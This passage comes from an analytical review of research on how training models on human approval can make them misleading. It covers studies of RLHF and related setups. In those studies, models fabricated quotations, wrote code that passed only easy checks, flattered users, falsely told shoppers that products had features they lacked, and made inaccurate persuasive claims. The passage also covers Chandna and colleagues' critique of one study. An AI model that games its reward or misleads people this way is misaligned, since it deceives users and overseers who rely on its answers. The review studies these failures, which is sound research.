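| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven measures, and adjusting for everything lowered it on six. The table gives no evidence that the adjusted rankings are better guides to capability, but it doesn't establish that the unadjusted ranking is better either, because the uncertainty range around every difference includes zero. The drop on all seven measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparisons use the same votes and many of the same models and so aren't independent tests.

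The comparison also leaves out GPT-5.3, Mistral Medium and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which could not be matched to the Epoch index. If style control corrects a few badly misplaced models and barely affects the rest, this test could miss that effect.

A ranking of models provides little evidence about how people judge individual answers. Suppose every model sometimes writes a persuasive falsehood and wins the vote whenever it does. If all models do this equally often, the ranking will depend on their other answers and may agree well with benchmarks. But each vote for a falsehood, used as a preference pair, would still train a reward model to score the falsehood higher.

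### Bias or quality

The same association between bold text and votes would appear if decoration swayed voters, if models used more bold text in their better answers, or if the bold text itself made answers better. In the last case, voters are right to prefer bold text, and style control removes a real merit from the model's score.

Research on teaching materials gives that last possibility some support. *What Wins a Vote?* cites a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people remember and apply what they read. But the learners weren't choosing between competing answers, and the same signals would presumably help people remember a wrong lesson too.

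The votes can't settle whether formatting accompanies quality or merely attracts votes. Highly rated models format more, with a correlation of 0.60 between a model's average formatting and its unadjusted rating. But the rating is calculated from those same votes, so either explanation would produce the correlation. Bold text was somewhat more strongly associated with winning in contests between low-rated models than between high-rated ones, which also has more than one explanation.

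The study calls for an experiment in which an arena adds or removes an answer's formatting at random. This would improve on the small tests of matched answers described earlier, mainly by using real users with their own questions.

Even that would not distinguish a helpful heading from a misleading one. An arena would also need some prompts with known answers, and it would have to format only the wrong answer in one group of contests and only the correct answer in another.

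The worked example shows how such a design could separate raters' ability to find errors from their preference for formatting. If raters find the error with probability d, and those who miss it choose the formatted answer with probability s, the wrong answer wins (1 − d)s of contests when it has the formatting and (1 − d)(1 − s) when it doesn't. The two shares add up to 1 − d. If they were 56% and 14%, they would add up to 70%, so raters would have found 30% of the errors, and those who missed them would have chosen the formatted answer 80% of the time. This would be the dangerous case, because formatting alone would decide whether the wrong answer won a majority.

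Showing a further group both answers in plain text would, whatever the result, teach us more about fluent errors than collecting another hundred thousand ordinary votes. In this example, the wrong answer should win 35% of the time, halfway between the other two results. A different figure would suggest that formatting also affects how many people notice the error, by making the text easier to check or by making it seem authoritative.

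### A model tuned for votes

Developers have reasons to care about these rankings and can adjust their models to improve them. In April 2025 Meta entered Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental on LMArena. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized "to optimize for human preference". LMArena also said that Meta's reading of its policy did not match what it expected of model providers, and that it was changing the policy. It then added the publicly released version of Maverick so that people could see its score.

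Two weeks later, the site singled out the experimental version as one of two models that fell when the ranking was adjusted for emoji and tone. Its advantage with voters therefore came at least partly from features associated with its manner. That doesn't show it was wrong more often than the public version, because a ranking by votes doesn't compare their accuracy.

Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, limits the ranking to models that are generally available to the public. This addresses cases where the model that earned the score differed from the one people could use, but developers can still tune the public model to please voters.

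A company can tune for votes without training on them. Companies test unreleased models on the site under code names, and LMArena counted more than 300 such tests by April 2025. Arena tells its users that their votes can directly influence which models "move forward". A company that enters several versions and releases the one with the most votes is doing best-of-N selection on whole models, with real voters in place of a reward model. If length itself attracts votes, LMSYS's estimate implies that a version with longer but otherwise no better answers would lead by about 43 rating points for each standard deviation in length.

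Researchers and Arena disagree about how evenly companies have had this opportunity. Willison quotes researchers who learned in late 2024, after submitting their own model, that some providers were privately testing multiple variants. Arena replied that some claims in their study lacked evidence, and that it samples the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. This dispute is mainly about fairness between companies. Equal access would leave the effect on the models the same or make it stronger, since more companies would be choosing the variants that win votes.

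Style control reduces the reward for length and formatting, but a developer can look for other ways to win votes that the adjustment doesn't cover. It didn't cover tone when Meta entered its experimental Maverick model.

### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down

OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o in the same month came from a different kind of feedback. An update made ChatGPT conspicuously flattering. It praised poor ideas and went along with users' doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and it noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

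A user who presses thumbs up or thumbs down is rating a single answer, so this episode wasn't a failure of pairwise comparison, though people often cite it as one. Each record contains a prompt, an answer and a verdict, with no second answer that might have exposed an error in the first. The raters are customers with a stake in the conversation, not paid annotators following instructions, and most customers presumably don't rate anything.

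Because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, it can also reflect how the user feels about the subject. In a comparison, both answers respond to the same prompt, so that feeling applies equally to both and doesn't affect which one the user prefers. But someone who learns from a single answer that their business plan won't work may press thumbs-down because the news is bad, even if the answer is accurate.

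Ratings also depend on which users respond. Suppose 1,000 people receive a fluent wrong answer, and only the 10% who notice the error are dissatisfied. If 5% of satisfied users press thumbs-up and 20% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, the answer receives 45 thumbs up and 20 down, so 69% of its ratings are positive. At the same response rates, a clumsy correct answer that leaves a fifth of its readers dissatisfied receives 40 of each, or 50% positive. These numbers are invented, but users who never discover a mistake do count as satisfied, and they usually press the button before acting on the advice.

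The GPT-4o case is therefore strong evidence that a product can become more pleasing and less honest when its training includes users' approval. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were responsible, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and named the ratings as one suspected cause. It provides almost no evidence about comparisons by annotators. OpenAI said the main reward signal had been limiting the flattery, but did not say how much of that signal came from human comparisons.

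Products also generate feedback that doesn't depend on anyone's stated opinion. In June 2026 Arena began ranking agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, by what happens during real work. The ranking counts, for example, whether users download the files a model makes, express disapproval or have to ask again. A download still depends on the user's impression of the file, but whether a command fails doesn't depend on how well the model describes what it did.

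Such measures can also mislead. Arena's score for responding to correction at first counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that got things right the first time earned none. In September 2026, Arena changed the score to include every turn that could be judged.

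## A training experiment with human judges, and the dispute over it

Wen and colleagues trained language models with RLHF and had people judge answers from before and after the training. They reported that RLHF raised approval but barely changed correctness, and that people became worse at spotting wrong answers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code, reran part of the experiment, and concluded that faults in the training setup may have produced much of the effect.

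### Two tasks and three rewards

In the first task, a model answered questions about passages from the QuALITY dataset, which average about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues reduced each question's four options to two, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose an option and argue for it. In the second task, a model wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a collection of difficult programming exercises. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with its problem, 34 on average.

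Each task had its own model, with about 7 billion parameters. For the reading questions, Llama 2 first learned to imitate 531 answers with arguments. For programming, DeepSeek-Coder first learned to imitate 2,148 correct programs. The researchers then trained both models further by reinforcement learning, using three different rewards:

- The arena reward, for reading questions, came from a reward model that had learned from 38,716 votes between pairs of answers on Chatbot Arena.
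- The task-specific reward, also for reading questions, came from a reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on single answers, each with its supporting argument. Those people had no time limit.
- The programming reward involved no reward model. A program earned 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise.

Only the arena reward came from pairwise comparisons. The programming reward imitates the way people check code. Participants in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing two. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. Full correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with their verdicts.

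### What the evaluators did

Wen and colleagues hired 35 people through the freelance marketplace Upwork to judge the reading answers. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten university students with Python experience judged the programs. The researchers had started with 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, and dismissed those who performed badly or worked carelessly in a practice round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. The remaining evaluators were therefore probably more careful than typical raters.

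Each evaluator judged one output at a time, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after RLHF. For a reading question, they saw the passage, the two options and the model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. For a program, they had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. The site blocked copying so that evaluators couldn't paste the program into ChatGPT.

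Unlike Arena voters, the judges had a financial incentive to be right. They were paid $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for an incorrect one. For a program, a correct and fully confident verdict paid $9.

But three minutes is too short to read the passage, which is roughly 3,700 words long and would take most people about a quarter of an hour. Evaluators could search for the relevant paragraph or check a quotation, but otherwise had to rely on the argument. They used the full three minutes for both models.

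They reported, in steps of 25 percentage points, how confident they were that an output was correct. Only confidence above 50% counted as approval, so "not sure" counted as disapproval.

### More approval without more correctness

RLHF barely changed correctness under any of the three rewards, but it changed the evaluators' verdicts a good deal. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. This keeps the comparison fair, because neither version's errors can come from harder questions than the other's.

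| Reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Nearly all of the additional approval went to wrong outputs. This can be worked out from the approval and error rates, because approving a wrong output raises both, whereas approving a right one raises approval and lowers the error rate. If correctness had stayed exactly the same, then out of every 100 outputs, approved wrong ones would have risen by about 8 with the arena reward, and approved right ones by about 1. With the task-specific reward, approved wrong outputs would have risen by about 11 and approved right ones would have fallen by about 5. In programming, approved wrong outputs would have risen by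 about 14 and approved right ones would have stayed level.

The 58.5% error rate is odd because the evaluators were choosing between two options. If the model is right about half the time, guessing would be wrong about 50% of the time. To do worse than that, the evaluators must have approved wrong answers more often than right ones. Some of the gap could be chance.

The samples were fairly small, with 250 questions for each comparison. Both versions of the model were right on 100 of these and both were wrong on another 100, so each false positive rate is based on about 100 questions. With one verdict per output, the rises of 18 to 24 points have a margin of error of about 13 points in either direction. The size of each rise is therefore uncertain, but none of the three is likely to be due to chance alone.

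RLHF raised the error rate of most evaluators (76% with the arena reward, 71% with the task-specific reward and 90% in programming), so the results don't come from a few gullible people. The statistical evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten evaluators. They spent slightly longer on programs from the RLHF version (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort.

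### How wrong outputs became convincing

Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' comments to find out what had persuaded them. In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. The starting model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained model's looked like real evidence. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong option with a long quotation full of economic figures, which the researchers describe as fabricated. The evaluator agreed and cited the statistics.

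The trained model also picked out genuine phrases that seemed to support a wrong answer. One question was whether the Belphins, characters in a story, are robots or aliens. The model's argument for aliens, the wrong answer, quoted a passage about travel between the stars, and the evaluator wrote that the model had provided the evidence needed. Checking that the quotation was real would not have exposed the error.

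The arguments also stopped contradicting themselves. In one case the starting model defended option A at length, then made points that favoured B, and the evaluator noticed. The trained model argued for the same wrong option throughout. Its fallacies became less obvious too, as in a chain of "since" clauses where only the last step failed to follow.

This comparison depends on how bad the starting model was. It was a small model trained on 531 examples, and its incoherence made many of its errors easy to spot. Almost any training that taught it to write a consistent paragraph would have removed that clue. A model that already writes well has less room for this kind of improvement, so its false positive rate may rise less.

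In programming, wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After RLHF, wrong programs could pass all of the evaluator's three to five tests. In one case, the program written after RLHF convinced the evaluator and the starting model's program did not, even though the first passed only 26.8% of the official tests and the second passed 58.3%.

The model predictably learned to pass easy tests, because it was rewarded for passing two of them. The evaluators' tests were new to it, but the researchers had designed the reward to resemble those tests.

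The programs also became harder to read, although the reward did not depend on readability. After RLHF, incorrect programs had more branching and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that make code easier to follow. Evaluators can sometimes see which case a program fails to handle by reading it, but if they can't follow the code, they have to rely on tests, which the trained model's programs were good at passing.

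Evaluators also used the shortcut of looking for lines that would crash on unusual input. In a problem about giving change to a queue of cinema customers, the starting model's program looked up the two previous customers without checking that there were any, and an evaluator spotted this immediately. The trained model's program was wrong, but it had no such line and passed all five of the evaluator's tests. Avoiding crashes is an improvement in itself, but here it also removed a clue that the program might be wrong.

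RLHF affected evaluators' confidence differently in the two tasks. For reading questions, they more often accepted a wrong answer with 100% confidence. For programs, their confidence mostly moved to 75%, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard and that passing a few tests proves little.

The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity instead of its output. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, but on the RLHF model their method did little better than guessing. A model that inserts flaws on cue may represent the difference between its good and bad programs more distinctly than one that has only learned to write code that passes easy tests.

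### Rewarding correctness instead

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models again with correctness as the reward. Reading answers were rewarded only if they chose the right option, and programs were rewarded only if they passed every test. Evaluators then judged the outputs for 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than with the other rewards. The reading model's arguments were generally unconvincing, since nothing had rewarded them, and evaluators often chose "not sure". In programming, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched correctness better.

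The control suggests that whether reinforcement learning makes these models misleading depends on the reward. But the reading model trained on correctness alone had not learned to explain its answers, so people gave little credit to the right ones. A developer who wants answers that are both correct and easy to check would have to reward both.

But the control compares a reward that tracks correctness perfectly with one that may hardly track it. The dispute is about why the reading rewards tracked correctness so poorly.

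### Stories that nobody in training could read

Chandna and colleagues first planned to extend the study to feedback from AI models. They reran the reading task with the arena reward, using the original code, and got the same training curves, with the reward going up and accuracy going slightly down.

They then noticed that each of their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A for some models and B for others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B to 88.5% of questions before any RLHF. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers hadn't known this.

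A model that always answers B chooses without using the story. If the correct answers are split evenly between A and B, it will be right half the time, and its arguments will support an answer it would have given anyway. Accuracy in the original experiment is consistent with this, since it was about 52% before RLHF and 50% after on questions with two options.

A possible explanation is in the code, which cut every story to 482 tokens during reinforcement learning, about a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can process 4,096 tokens at once, which is too few for the average story but over eight times what it was given. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether each shortened one still contained enough information to settle the question. It judged that 86–88% did not.

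A model that correctly answered every question it had enough information for, and guessed the rest, would therefore score only 56–57%. To score higher, it would have to find clues in the wording of the options.

The reward model had even less information, because its input in the code left out the story. The input contained the question, the two options, and the policy's answer with its argument. This applied to both rewards used for the reading task during reinforcement learning, and the task-specific reward model was also trained on examples without the story. The evaluators in the final study did have the story.

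In the terms of the worked example, such a judge has almost no chance of finding the error. A reward model could in principle check the answer about 1,001 by dividing by 7, because the question contains everything needed. But a judge that hasn't been given the story can't work out by reasoning whether the Belphins are robots, so it can only score how plausible the argument sounds.

Together, the two omissions left the policy with almost no way to earn reward by being right. It usually couldn't identify the correct option, and the reward model couldn't either. Training would therefore probably leave accuracy flat and make arguments more persuasive, even if the arena voters whose choices trained the reward model had never preferred a fluent wrong answer. The flat accuracy in the reading task is thus very weak evidence about bias in human comparisons.

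The control run may help separate the two omissions. The reading model became more accurate in that run, where the reward tracked correctness. The paper does not specify whether the run used the same shortened stories, but if it did, the reward model's missing story would explain more of the original result than the policy's.

Readers of the paper had little chance to notice any of this. The main text describes the method as a standard RLHF pipeline. An appendix lists the reward models' inputs without mentioning the story, but it also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, even though the policy was given part of it. A reader could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

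### The rerun with the whole story

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the full story available to both the policy and the reward model. This required a model that could process long texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which accepts 128,000 tokens. They also had the policy reason before answering, whereas the original policy answered first and then justified its answer.

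This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. Under these conditions, getting more answers right was apparently part of the easiest way to raise the reward model's score.

Besides restoring the story, the rerun made several other changes, some of which also favoured correctness. The new reward model had instructions to determine whether the answer was correct. The policy's prompt described a checker that would compare its quotations with the story and mark the inaccurate ones, and the reward model had instructions not to trust those. Invented quotations were among the main ways the original model had fooled people. So the rerun shows that a well-informed judge can reward correctness when it is looking for errors and has been told which quotations are genuine. Raters and reward models in ordinary chat training often have less help.

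To isolate the effect of the missing text, the researchers kept the new model and prompts but cut the policy's stories again and hid the story from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance. Comparison with the full-story run shows that access to the story made a very large difference to what the model could learn.

However, the run with the cuts restored also failed to reproduce the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking by that pattern, so they report that it had already disappeared. The cause must be the new model, the new prompts or chance variation between runs, but they did not run the experiments needed to identify which. They take the result as a sign that the original finding was fragile.

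That reading is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that the reward hacking in the original training runs was entirely due to the missing text. If that were so, removing the text again should have brought the hacking back. The missing text explains why accuracy couldn't rise much, but it doesn't by itself explain why accuracy fell in one version and not in the other.

Chandna and colleagues also define reward hacking more narrowly than the claim in dispute. In the original study, accuracy only slipped from 52% to 50%, and the worrying result was that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same. A run in which the reward climbs and accuracy stays near chance could produce the same result with people, even though it wouldn't count as reward hacking under their definition. They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how persuasive the wrong answers from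 any of their runs were.

They reran the experiment only with the arena reward. They expect the task-specific reward to have the same problem, since its reward model wasn't given the story either, but they didn't test this. Each run with full stories took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and the team had an academic budget.

### Shorter cuts in the programming task

The critique of the programming experiment is milder. The experiment's code cut problem descriptions to 384 tokens, which affected about a third of them, and limited the programs to the same length. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit on programs may have encouraged dense code, because a program that ran over would be cut off and fail. This could explain part of the loss of readability that made programs harder to evaluate. When the end of a problem was missing, the model might also have added branches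 to cover cases it had to guess at.

They did not retrain the programming model, and they say they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts accounted for most of the effect. There are good reasons to agree. About two thirds of the problems fit within the limit. The reward also separated some right programs from wrong ones, because it ran them on two real tests, whereas the reading rewards came from a judge that had never seen the evidence. And the cuts don't obviously explain why wrong programs became so good at passing the evaluators' tests, whereas the reward itself would be expected to have that effect.

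The critique therefore weakens the programming result less than the reading results. The programming result is also the furthest from pairwise comparison, because its training never used a person's preference between two answers. It supports the more general worry that training against a quick check produces work that passes quick checks. Many raters presumably check code in much the same way, and a reward model trained on their choices might have a similar effect, but this experiment didn't include one.

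### Whether the missing text was a flaw

The December 2025 version of the critique, on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that flaws in the reward were part of the design, and that they were building a "model organism", a model created with a known problem so that people can study it. They did not instruct the models to deceive anyone, train them on examples of deception or explicitly reward it. They therefore consider the misleading behaviour unintended, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

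They defend shortening the stories by saying that popular training software commonly truncates long texts. The largest laboratories may be able to afford training on full documents, but many other companies can't. They say that withholding the story from the reward model imitates hurried raters, who don't have time to check a long article for every answer. They also cite earlier studies in which the judges of arguments about the same stories couldn't read the whole text.

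The comparison with hurried raters is partly fair. The evaluators in this study had three minutes for a passage that takes 15 minutes to read. Raters and reward models also judge many claims without seeing the evidence. Someone comparing two answers about tax law may have no more access to the relevant statute than this reward model had to the story.

Even a hurried rater can look something up, and because raters may catch errors this way, training still rewards accuracy somewhat. Chandna and colleagues note that the judges in the earlier studies had other help, such as an opposing argument or a tool that verified quotations. The reward model here had neither.

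The comparison doesn't justify shortening the stories for the policy, because a rater's lack of time is no reason to withhold text from the model. Truncation may be common, as the reply says, but a developer who found that seven eighths of the training questions were unanswerable would normally fix the data. The paper also presented its results as what happens under "standard, innocuous practices", in contrast with studies that use rewards designed to be exploited. A reader can accept the experiment as a model organism, but not also as a measurement of the effects of standard practice.

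### Persuading people who had the passage

None of these faults affects the final measurements. The gold labels were sound, and the evaluators could consult the full passage and didn't know which model had written what. They accepted many more wrong answers after RLHF. The policy had learned to write arguments that persuaded people with the evidence in front of them, even though it mostly couldn't see that evidence itself and the judge that trained it never saw it.

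This could happen in practice wherever models answer questions about documents, records or events that neither they nor the reward model can consult. The experiment doesn't reliably estimate how large the effect would be when they can. The false positive rate rose by 23.5 points under the arena reward, but the setup made correctness almost impossible to learn, and the starting model's errors were unusually easy to catch. Both probably inflated the rise. However, production training may apply far more optimization pressure to far more capable models, which could make the effect larger.

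Chandna and colleagues agree that, in theory, optimizing for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. But they are skeptical about how much of that incentive takes effect when the feedback comes from annotators, and they don't think this experiment can answer that question.

Their own rerun can't settle the question either, because a model can become more accurate while its remaining wrong answers become more convincing. Suppose training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, as in the rerun, but also raised the false positive rate from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study. Wrong answers that people accept would fall from about 24% of all outputs to about 20%, but people would catch only three in ten errors, down from more than five in ten. Testing whether this happened would require showing the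 rerun's remaining wrong answers to people given three minutes and the passage.

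## Other training runs that measured both persuasion and accuracy

Wen and colleagues found that approval rose while correctness stayed flat. The best-known contrary evidence comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, one of the first large language models trained on people's comparisons of answers.

### A model that became more truthful

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text. They first trained it to imitate answers that contractors had written. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers split each ranking into pairwise comparisons for RLHF, so nine ranked answers gave 36 pairs.

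In 85% of comparisons, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's. In tasks such as summarizing, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, they marked invented information in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. They could check each claim against the text, but if contractors missed polished inventions during training, they might have missed them here too.

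A separate test didn't depend on the contractors. *TruthfulQA* (2021) is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Declining to comment counts as true but not informative, so the more demanding score counts only answers that are both. The largest models scored as follows:

| Training stage | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
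| GPT-3 | 28% | 25% |
| After imitating written answers | 52% | 27% |
| After RLHF | 76% | 75% |
| After RLHF with ordinary text mixed in (InstructGPT) | 71% | 69% |

Imitation made the answers true more often, but it barely increased the share that were both true and informative. Nearly all the increase in that share came from the stage that used comparisons.

The size of that gain is uncertain. Language models trained to grade answers did the scoring. When people graded the answers, the improvement over GPT-3 was, in the paper's words, "small but significant", and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. InstructGPT's lead over the imitation stage also shrank from 42 points to 11 when the prompt told the models to decline unless they were certain. On some reading comprehension tests, RLHF lowered accuracy, and mixing ordinary text into the training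 recovered only part of the loss.

Still, training on human comparisons made this model more truthful on several measures. The contractors had passed a screening test, worked from detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat. OpenAI also told them to reward humility about what a model doesn't know, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this made InstructGPT hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite preference in public datasets, where hedges were more common in rejected answers. If Ouyang and colleagues are right, instructions can change whether raters prefer hedged answers.

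None of these measures shows whether InstructGPT's remaining errors became more convincing, but one example suggests that they might have. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 replied with nonsense about the flavour of enlightenment, while InstructGPT wrote that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers picked this prompt to illustrate a weakness, so it can't show how often such answers occurred.

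### A shop where customers can't inspect the goods

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, also trained models on comparisons, but their models became less truthful. In their main task, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The chatbot has a table of each product's features, while the customer sees at most the prices and has to ask about everything else. No people took part in the training. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, plays the customer, decides what to buy, and then picks the better of two chats.

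The researchers measured both the customer's satisfaction and what the customer gained. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1, and overpaying for a suitable product lowers the score proportionately.

During training, satisfaction rose while benefit fell. Llama 2 7B ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average benefit of −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, the customer must have bought something unsuitable in at least 71% of the chats. In one example, the customer wants 8K resolution, which none of the three products has, but the trained chatbot claims that two of them do.

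Suppose the customer compares that chat with an honest one, in which the seller admits to having nothing suitable. A customer who can't inspect the products has good reason to prefer the seller who appears to offer the right one, however plainly either seller writes. Pairwise comparison cancels out a user's feelings about a subject only when both answers give the same news, and here the false answer wins because its news is better.

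Liang and colleagues then repeated the training with one change: the customer learned whether the purchase met the requirement before choosing between the chats. This time Llama 2 7B ended with an average benefit of 0.18 and an average satisfaction of 0.41.

They also recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two versions of another model, Llama 3 8B. The versions differed in when the simulated customer judged the chats during training.

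| | Judged before the outcome | Judged after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating at the end of the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating once they knew the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the chat, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one had served them much worse. A developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to choose the better chatbot. The human study didn't include the model from before this training, so it compares two kinds of feedback and can't show how much RLHF itself changed people's outcomes.

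### Knowing the answer but not giving it

A chatbot might mislead customers because training has confused it about the products, or because it no longer accurately reports the information it has. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, investigated this with the models from the shopping experiment. They made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios. The chatbot's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that the product lacked it, or didn't mention the feature. Another language model then read each reply and recorded what the chatbot claimed. The table gives the share of replies in which Llama 3 8B claimed the product had the feature.

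| Chatbot's information about the feature | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Across all three versions, the share of replies that matched the chatbot's information fell from 71% to 44%. More than 80% of replies after RLHF received the top satisfaction rating, which the paper reports as a 48% increase.

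To estimate what the model "believed", the researchers put the same questions to it as multiple choice and recorded the probability it gave to each option. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index", named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth:

index = 1 − |correlation between estimated belief and claim|

An index of 0 means that the model's claims always match its beliefs or always contradict them, and 1 means that the two are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model still had the right information but had become less committed to reporting it. The table fits that conclusion, though multiple-choice probabilities may not reflect what determines the model's ordinary replies.

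The paper also reports a 57.8% rise in paltering, or misleading people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. This figure is less reliable than those in the table because a language model did the labelling. When people labelled examples of the various kinds of bullshit, they agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance.

Liang and colleagues also gave Llama 3 8B general tests of factual accuracy before and after its training in the shop, and the changes were smaller. Its average score on four tests for invented content went from 44% to 43%, with two scores rising slightly and two falling. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model recognizes invented content in a given text, not whether it writes any, accuracy fell from 57% to 50% for answers to questions, from 58% to 51% for summaries, and from 58% to 57% for dialogue.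 These results suggest that learning to please customers in one narrow task did limited damage elsewhere.

### A reward for changing minds

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried to make language models persuasive and tested them in three studies with nearly 77,000 UK adults. Most participants discussed a political issue with a model instructed to argue for a particular position. They rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

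The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how far a reply would move the person's opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change. This is best-of-N selection with a reward model trained on changes in opinion instead of choices between answers.

With two open Llama models, this selection moved opinions 2.3 points further and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. A language model with web search rated the claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Training the same models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, without a clear change in persuasion.

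The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, and selection by the reward model added about one claim per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore lean towards treating inaccuracy as a by-product. Perhaps a model that has to make more claims runs out of accurate ones.

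Even as a by-product, the increase in inaccurate claims can be large. In the conditions estimated to be most persuasive, models made about 22 factual claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16%. The most persuasive conditions therefore produced between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one across all conditions.

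Two versions of GPT-4o differed more than the Llama models did. The March 2025 version, which predates the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew, moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 one, but its claims were less accurate by 12.5 percentage points. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained each version, so nobody outside the company can say whether human comparisons contributed.

Rewarding a model for changing a rater's mind is different from asking the rater which answer is better. Suppose a model has to argue that 1,001 is prime. Any rater who did the multiplication would prefer a reply that mentions 7 × 143. But that reply would also move the rater away from the assigned position, so a reward for persuasion would score it lower than saying nothing. More careful raters improve a comparison-based reward because they pick the correct answer more often. With a persuasion reward,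 they make a false position harder to argue, but the model is still rewarded most for whichever argument for that position works best.

Rewards for persuasion and pairwise preferences can also differ when every claim is true. A rater who already knows that 1,001 is 7 × 143 would pick that answer in a comparison, but reading it wouldn't change the rater's mind, so the persuasion reward would be zero. Hackenburg and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence about the effects of training a model to persuade, but weak evidence about ordinary preference data.

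### Competing for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) also trained models on choices between two texts, but readers chose the one they would act on. Two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, each based on a real product description, biography or news article. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people, who read two messages without seeing the source and chose one. El and Zou then trained each model to imitate the messages the majority chose and, in one version, to predict the audience's comments as well.

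The table shows the results of the version with comments. GPT-4o checked each message against its source for misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task | Model | Contests won against untrained model | False or misleading messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
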